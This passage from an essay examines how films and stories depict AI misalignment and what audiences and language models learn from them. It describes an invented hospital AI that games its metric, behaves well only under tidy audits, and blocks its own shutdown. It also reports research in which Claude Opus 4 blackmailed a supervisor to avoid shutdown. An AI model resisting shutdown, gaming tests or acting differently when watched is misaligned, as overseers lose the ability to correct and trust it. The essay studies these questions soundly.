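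Noessel averaged the critics' scores of the films that taught each lesson. Films in which AI is truly alien averaged 93%, and those in which humans are irrelevant to it averaged 76%. Films about inherently evil AI averaged 64%, and those in which AI learns to value life averaged 40%. These scores should encourage anyone writing about an AI that is indifferent to humans. But films in which an AI interprets its instructions in surprising ways averaged only 52%, so critics weren't simply rewarding accuracy. Critics' scores also don't measure ticket sales, and some of the averages are based on very few films.

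He combined the two aims in a top-ten list. A film or series earned a point for each lesson that matched a demand and lost five for spreading a myth, and he multiplied the total by the critics' score. A work with four matching lessons and a 90% score would get 3.6, more than the 3.0 for one with five lessons and 60%. The series *Person of Interest*, in which two surveillance AIs oppose each other, came first. *The Terminator*, whose picture Russell won't allow next to his interviews, came eighth.

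Perhaps a film only has to be accurate about the problem its makers want people to act on. The novelist Max Harms recounts how Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983 and then ordered a review of computer security. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer, and an AI nearly starts a world war. Reagan was concerned about the hacking, which was the more realistic part of the plot.

Writers also get conflicting advice about how much to explain. *AI Fables* recommends stories short enough to tell around a fire, each with one lesson. In the comments, Olsberg describes a project with the opposite aim, a "complete chain of events" from roughly the present day to catastrophe. A fable can leave out how the disaster happens, so sceptics may say that it never could. A complete chain answers that objection, but each added event makes the whole scenario less probable, even though the extra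 detail can make it seem more likely to readers (the conjunction fallacy).

The length of the work should determine how much of a causal chain it includes. A novel or a series has room for the whole chain and for characters who question each step. A two-hour film that tries to include ten steps will explain most of them in one line of dialogue each, and viewers will remember the action scenes instead. The film would do better to show one idea twice, first where it looks harmless and then where the danger is clear.

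### Turning the hospital into a film

A film of this kind could be based on the earlier invented example of a hospital where an AI system improved recorded waiting times by registering patients late.

The late registrations take up only the first act, because if they were the whole fault, viewers would think the hospital just needed a better-designed score. Ruth, who manages the hospital's data, finds people sitting in a corridor who aren't in the computer's records. She has the score repaired, and her colleagues buy a cake to celebrate. But the system has learned to keep the waiting room empty, which for a year looks the same as treating people quickly. Such a tidy goal is a simplification, since what a real system has learned might not correspond to any phrase in English, and Ruth might never be able to say what it was.

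The opponent is the system, which has no face or voice and appears only through rosters and bed lists. One evening a woman with a sprained ankle sits in the waiting room and sees a doctor within ten minutes. A man with chest pain is coughing and doesn't want to infect anyone, so he waits in his car. The system leaves him there for three hours because he isn't in the waiting room, not out of malice. Ruth argues about this with the hospital's director, who remembers two patients dying in a crowded corridor before the system arrived. He is a decent man with a good reason for his mistake, so viewers can't blame everything on him. The car park makes the fault much too easy to see, though, because in a real hospital the pattern might show up only across thousands of records.

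The man survives, and Ruth demands an audit. The auditors give the system 200 invented patients, and it treats them all in order of medical need. As the director reads out the result, viewers who remember the car park know that something is wrong. Ruth notices that the invented patients all arrive exactly on the minute. When she makes their arrival times less tidy, the system drops the ones waiting outside from the list. This could happen without the system planning it. Its training may have included tidy simulations that penalized it for ignoring sick people, so it learned to behave well in those. This part of the story is mostly accurate, except that Ruth finds the difference in only one evening.

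The next problem is scale, because one bad night at one hospital isn't a catastrophe. Suppose all ten hospitals in the city have bought the same system, and each can treat 100 emergency patients a day. A flu epidemic brings in 400 patients on the first day, and the number grows by 20% a day. When a waiting room starts to fill, the system locks the front doors and directs people to another hospital. This works while the city has room, and the director can truthfully say that everyone is getting treatment. Five days after the start there are about 995 patients, and the next day there are about 1,194. All ten hospitals lock their doors, leaving about 194 people outside.

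The crisis unfolds at the speed of the flu, so Ruth has most of a week and the film has time for a second act. It is realistic that every copy fails at the same time, but less realistic that the danger depends on an epidemic, since a more capable system could have caused a disaster without one.

Two of the three senior managers have to sign a form in the same room to switch the system off. The system draws up the rosters, and since the audit no two of them have worked the same shift. Switching it off would fill the waiting room, so the system has a reason to keep the managers apart, and it has done so using only the rosters. Ruth breaks the glass on a fire alarm. A fire officer explained in the first act that the alarm cuts the power to the locks and that no software can override it. The crowd comes in from the cold, two managers arrive to find out what is burning, and they sign the form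 on the reception desk. A nurse starts writing names on a whiteboard.

This ending is the least accurate part of the film. A system that could keep three managers apart for weeks might well have anticipated the fire alarm. The people outside can also come back in, whereas nobody could reverse a takeover. The film depicts misalignment on a scale people survive. A writer who wants a takeover would have to cut the alarm and probably much of the week.

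The last scene makes the ending less reassuring. In spring the supplier brings a new version, which has treated all 500 invented patients correctly, including those with untidy arrival times. The director hands Ruth the approval form and a pen, and Ruth asks who invented the patients.

### Ten questions to ask of a draft

1. What does the machine want, and how did it come to want that?
2. Would a better-worded order have prevented the disaster? If so, is that what the audience should believe?
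3. What does the machine do to someone who isn't in its way?
4. Does it ever hurt or taunt anyone when this doesn't help its goal?
5. Why hasn't the same fault already caused trouble elsewhere, and what are the other copies doing?
6. How does the machine behave when it seems to be under test, and how could a character find out?
7. What limits its speed and power, and does the audience learn this before the plot depends on it?
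8. What would people lose by switching it off, and what would it do to stop them?
9. If a decent person replaced the human villain, how much of the disaster would still happen?
10. Which events are there because they are likely, and which because the story needed them?

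## Finding out what audiences, and AI models, take from the story

A writer can answer all ten questions and still not know what viewers will take from the film, and viewers' reactions in the cinema are a poor guide. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the audience of *The Daily Show* how the AI model GPT-4 had deceived a person into helping it past a website's check for bots, and the audience gasped. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares his version with the transcripts. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, and had given it a fake name, a credit card and an account on a site where people take on odd jobs. The deception may still be worrying, but the audience was reacting to a story in which the AI thought up the whole scheme by itself.

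### Measuring more than fear

To find out whether a film conveyed misalignment, researchers could ask viewers to predict what a machine will do in a situation the film didn't show. For example, they could describe an AI that runs a reservoir and has learned the goal of keeping it full, then ask what it will do to a man who swims there and to a town that needs the water in a drought. Viewers who have learned only that AI is dangerous will probably expect it to drown the swimmer, while those who understood misalignment will expect it to ignore him and cut off the town's water. Both groups may be equally frightened, so asking how much they worry about AI wouldn't tell them apart.

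The researchers would also have to assign viewers to films at random, because people who choose to see a film about AI differ from people who don't. Suppose 30% of viewers of an earthquake film get both predictions right, compared with 32% for a killer-robot film and 55% for the new film (invented figures). If both AI films raise worry by the same amount, viewers learned more from the new one without becoming more worried. A second test a month later would show whether they remembered what they learned.

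The best-known experiments on fiction and belief test something simpler.

### False facts from short stories

Readers pick up information from fiction, including false information. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories and, after a short delay, took a general knowledge test. Some stories contained errors, such as a narrator who has sailed across "the Atlantic Ocean, the largest ocean in the world", an example given in *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021). Other versions correctly named the Pacific or named no ocean. The errors made people more likely to give the wrong answer and less likely to give the right one, while correct statements helped them answer correctly. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

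Readers also became more likely to believe they had known these "facts" before the experiment, even wrong answers that people who hadn't read the story rarely gave. So we can't find out what a film taught people just by asking them.

A disclaimer at the start of a film would probably do little. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) found that warning students about errors in the stories didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Readers also draw conclusions that no character states. In *Inferring facts from fiction* (2012), readers combined two statements from different parts of a story, and their deductions affected their later answers. So a film in which the danger ends when the hero smashes a robot may teach viewers that smashing the robot is enough.

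Houts tested whether obvious mistakes made readers more wary. The first two facts in each story were either true or absurd (one absurd claim was that the *Titanic* carried the Pilgrims). A third fact was true, slightly wrong or absurd. The early absurdities didn't protect readers from a later error, but they made readers learn less from a later truth. A thriller that gets computers absurdly wrong in its first act may therefore teach viewers less when it gets misalignment right in its third act. This is one master's thesis about trivia, so applying the result to films is a guess.

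Learning about misalignment also differs from learning a fact such as the name of an ocean. A viewer could correctly remember that Skynet was protecting itself and still expect the reservoir's AI to drown the swimmer.

### A survey about killer robots

As they explain in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about their attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human making the decision, and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected the answers. Neither the order of the questions nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole, and an earlier survey by Carpenter had also found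 that the label didn't matter.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the keenest fans. But the researchers didn't choose who had watched the films, so the fans may already have differed from other people. In other American surveys, people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI and gene editing. The reminder's effect could also be chance, because it appeared only among the keenest fans, who were a small group. And the survey asked about autonomous weapons, not misaligned ones, so even a large effect would be little evidence of what people learn about misalignment from films.

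Few people in the survey mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears. Young and Carpenter infer that the weapons themselves frighten people more than the films do. That is plausible, but the experiments by Marsh and colleagues are a reason for caution, because people who misremember where they learned a fact might also misremember where a fear came from. The weapons expert Paul Scharre, whom ICDS (2018) quotes, is "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate on autonomous weapons. He could be right about the people in that debate even if the films have hardly affected anyone else.

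Fiction can also have unintended effects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics, the effect people usually expect. Anyone testing a film about a reckless AI company should ask viewers about their attitudes to violence as well as to AI.

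### Have AI films dulled concern or inflated it?

Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, says in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that Hollywood has managed to "inoculate the general public" against the idea that machines will take over. He thinks "we've cried wolf enough times" that people have stopped listening, and he admits that even he feels a little silly talking about it. The documentary introduces his remarks with a clip from *Terminator 2* in which a robot crushes a skull.

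Agar and Vilaça's *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) makes the opposite complaint. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat. Using a phrase from the psychologist Elke Weber, they argue that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying about Skynet may leave too little for climate change, which has no comparable villain. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a film with appealing actors.

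That distinction is useful and fits the good-story bias. But Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT gave people a real reason to worry somewhat more, and they don't estimate how much worry about AI is justified. So they can argue that some of the worry has a bad cause, but not that people worry too much.

The two complaints are easier to compare when stated as predictions. To test them, researchers could show an AI film to half of a group and an unrelated film to the other half, then read a sober warning from an AI researcher to half of each audience.

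| What the researchers measure | If films dull concern | If films draw too much worry |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI just after the film | Little change | Rises |
| How much the warning adds | Less among those who saw the AI film | No clear prediction |
| Worry about climate change | No change | Falls |

Both could be true, since a film might make people more afraid of robots and also make a researcher who warns about AI sound like one of its characters. One screening is a weak test of Nolan's claim, which concerns decades of films. Following the same people for years would be better, although it would be hard to find many participants who had never heard of the Terminator. Young and Carpenter's survey counts slightly against Nolan, because the heaviest viewers were more worried about autonomous weapons.

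### Reagan and *The Day After*

People who hope a film could change AI policy sometimes point to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". A government adviser told the director that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had watched it as if "turned to stone". In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles. In the popular account, the film changed Reagan's mind about nuclear war and so led to the treaty.

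*The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the arms race, suggests otherwise. Reagan had been very concerned about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign. This concern led to his plan for a missile defence and to his interest in abolishing nuclear weapons, which he mostly kept to himself. The film may have strengthened a conviction he already held, but it wasn't a turning point. The diary entry records how he felt, and the treaty came four years later, when the Soviet Union had a new leader.

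Reagan's review of computer security after *WarGames* is better evidence of influence, because it came soon after he saw the film and dealt with the same subject. If a minister praises an AI film and later proposes an AI law, we should check what she said about AI before she saw the film.

### What AI models learn from stories about AI

Stories about AI now reach language models as well as people, because the models' training text includes novels, film scripts and arguments about AI risk. Some researchers worry that a model learns from this text how AIs behave and then behaves that way itself, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer describes a harmless example in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered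 in German.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the more worrying example, in which the model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor at a simulated company to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model had found evidence in the company's email that the supervisor about to shut it down was having an affair.

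Anthropic's test, in which a model reads about an affair and a shutdown in the same inbox, is already close to a film plot. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that its prompts may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. The model may connect the affair and the shutdown because they would be connected in a story. Willison (2026) also quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

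In *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, Mark Keavney proposed an easy way to test how stories influence AI models. The researcher gives a model a description of an AI that is going to be replaced by a newer one with different values, written either dramatically, like science fiction, or plainly. The researcher then asks the model either to write a science fiction story about what happens next or to predict it realistically.

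| | Dramatic description | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story | Misbehaviour is no surprise | Shows whether the model adds the rogue-AI plot by itself |
| Make a realistic prediction | Shows whether the wording affects a sober forecast | The baseline |

The comparison between the two realistic predictions matters most. If the AI misbehaves more often in the one with the dramatic description, the pattern from fiction has spread beyond fiction. But the comparison measures what a model expects of another AI, which may differ from what it would do itself. Dramatic wording can also suggest higher stakes, which alone might lead a sensible forecaster to expect more misbehaviour.

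There is also an explanation that doesn't involve fiction. *AI self-preservation is probably due to instruction* found that models would use almost any goal in their instructions, even a ridiculous one, to justify harmful behaviour. Based on the argument about instrumental goals, we would expect this even from a system that had never read about HAL. One weakness of the experiments is that Claude usually recognized them as tests.

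### Changing what the models read

In the strongest test of the theory so far, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

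The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations from only some of the questions. The last column shows the result after the usual later training to be a helpful and safe assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations | Covered situations, after later training |
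|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training text about AI clearly affects a model's answers, but the bad examples had much less effect than the good ones. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and did not raise it in others. After the later training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, the rate after later training was about 43%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

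The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed nonfiction about AI as well as stories about evil robots, and the added documents included research papers and news articles along with science fiction passages and film summaries. Nonfiction may do as much harm as novels. Transformer reports that an earlier Claude model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deception. The experiment also had models choose between two written options, which is very different from blackmailing someone.

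In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the blackmail. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chats and didn't prepare it to act alone with access to someone's email. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

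They then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This shows that stories can improve a model, but not that science fiction caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but The Next Web's headline leaves out that qualification. To settle the question, someone would have to train one model on data that excludes science fiction but keeps all other text about AI, and compare it with a model trained on both.

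### Should writers worry about their AI readers?

A single novel is a tiny part of a model's training data. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, equal to about 42,000 such novels, to get their six-point increase. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because reviews, summaries and jokes repeat it, but most stories never become that famous.

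Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Alexander Turner, who studies it at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", but he thought the mechanism was probably real and could matter a great deal. He said this before the 2026 experiments, which make the mechanism more credible. Others in the same article dismiss the problem or think it is easy to fix. Developers could remove stories about rogue AIs from the training text, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns not to imitate them.

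Later training can also greatly reduce misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues cut a Claude model's rate of misbehavior in tests like the blackmail one from 22% to about 1% by training it on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical problems. These conversations came to only 3 million tokens, or about 23 novels. The researchers caution that the model could still misbehave in situations nobody has tested, and that the method may work less well on more capable systems.

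A novelist has little reason to leave a misaligned machine out of a book for the sake of future models. Leaving it out would deprive human readers of a warning, and developers are much better placed to handle the effect on models. The text most worth keeping from models may be technical. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in Transformer for filtering discussions of security measures out of training data. A misaligned model would then have to work out how to get around those measures itself, and might make a mistake that exposes it.

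A writer who wants a story to improve how AI models behave probably needs to do more than add a friendly AI character. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind AI companion, but this worked much less well than their short documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Those documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The stories that helped Claude also described the AI's reasons for its actions.

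A scene of temptation is good drama too. In a film about the reservoir, a second AI in the next valley could consider keeping its water, think about the people downstream and open the gates. But human viewers may conclude that engineers only need to pick the AI with the better character. The writer can prevent this by giving both systems the same perfect test results, so that nobody in either valley knows which kind of AI they have until the drought.
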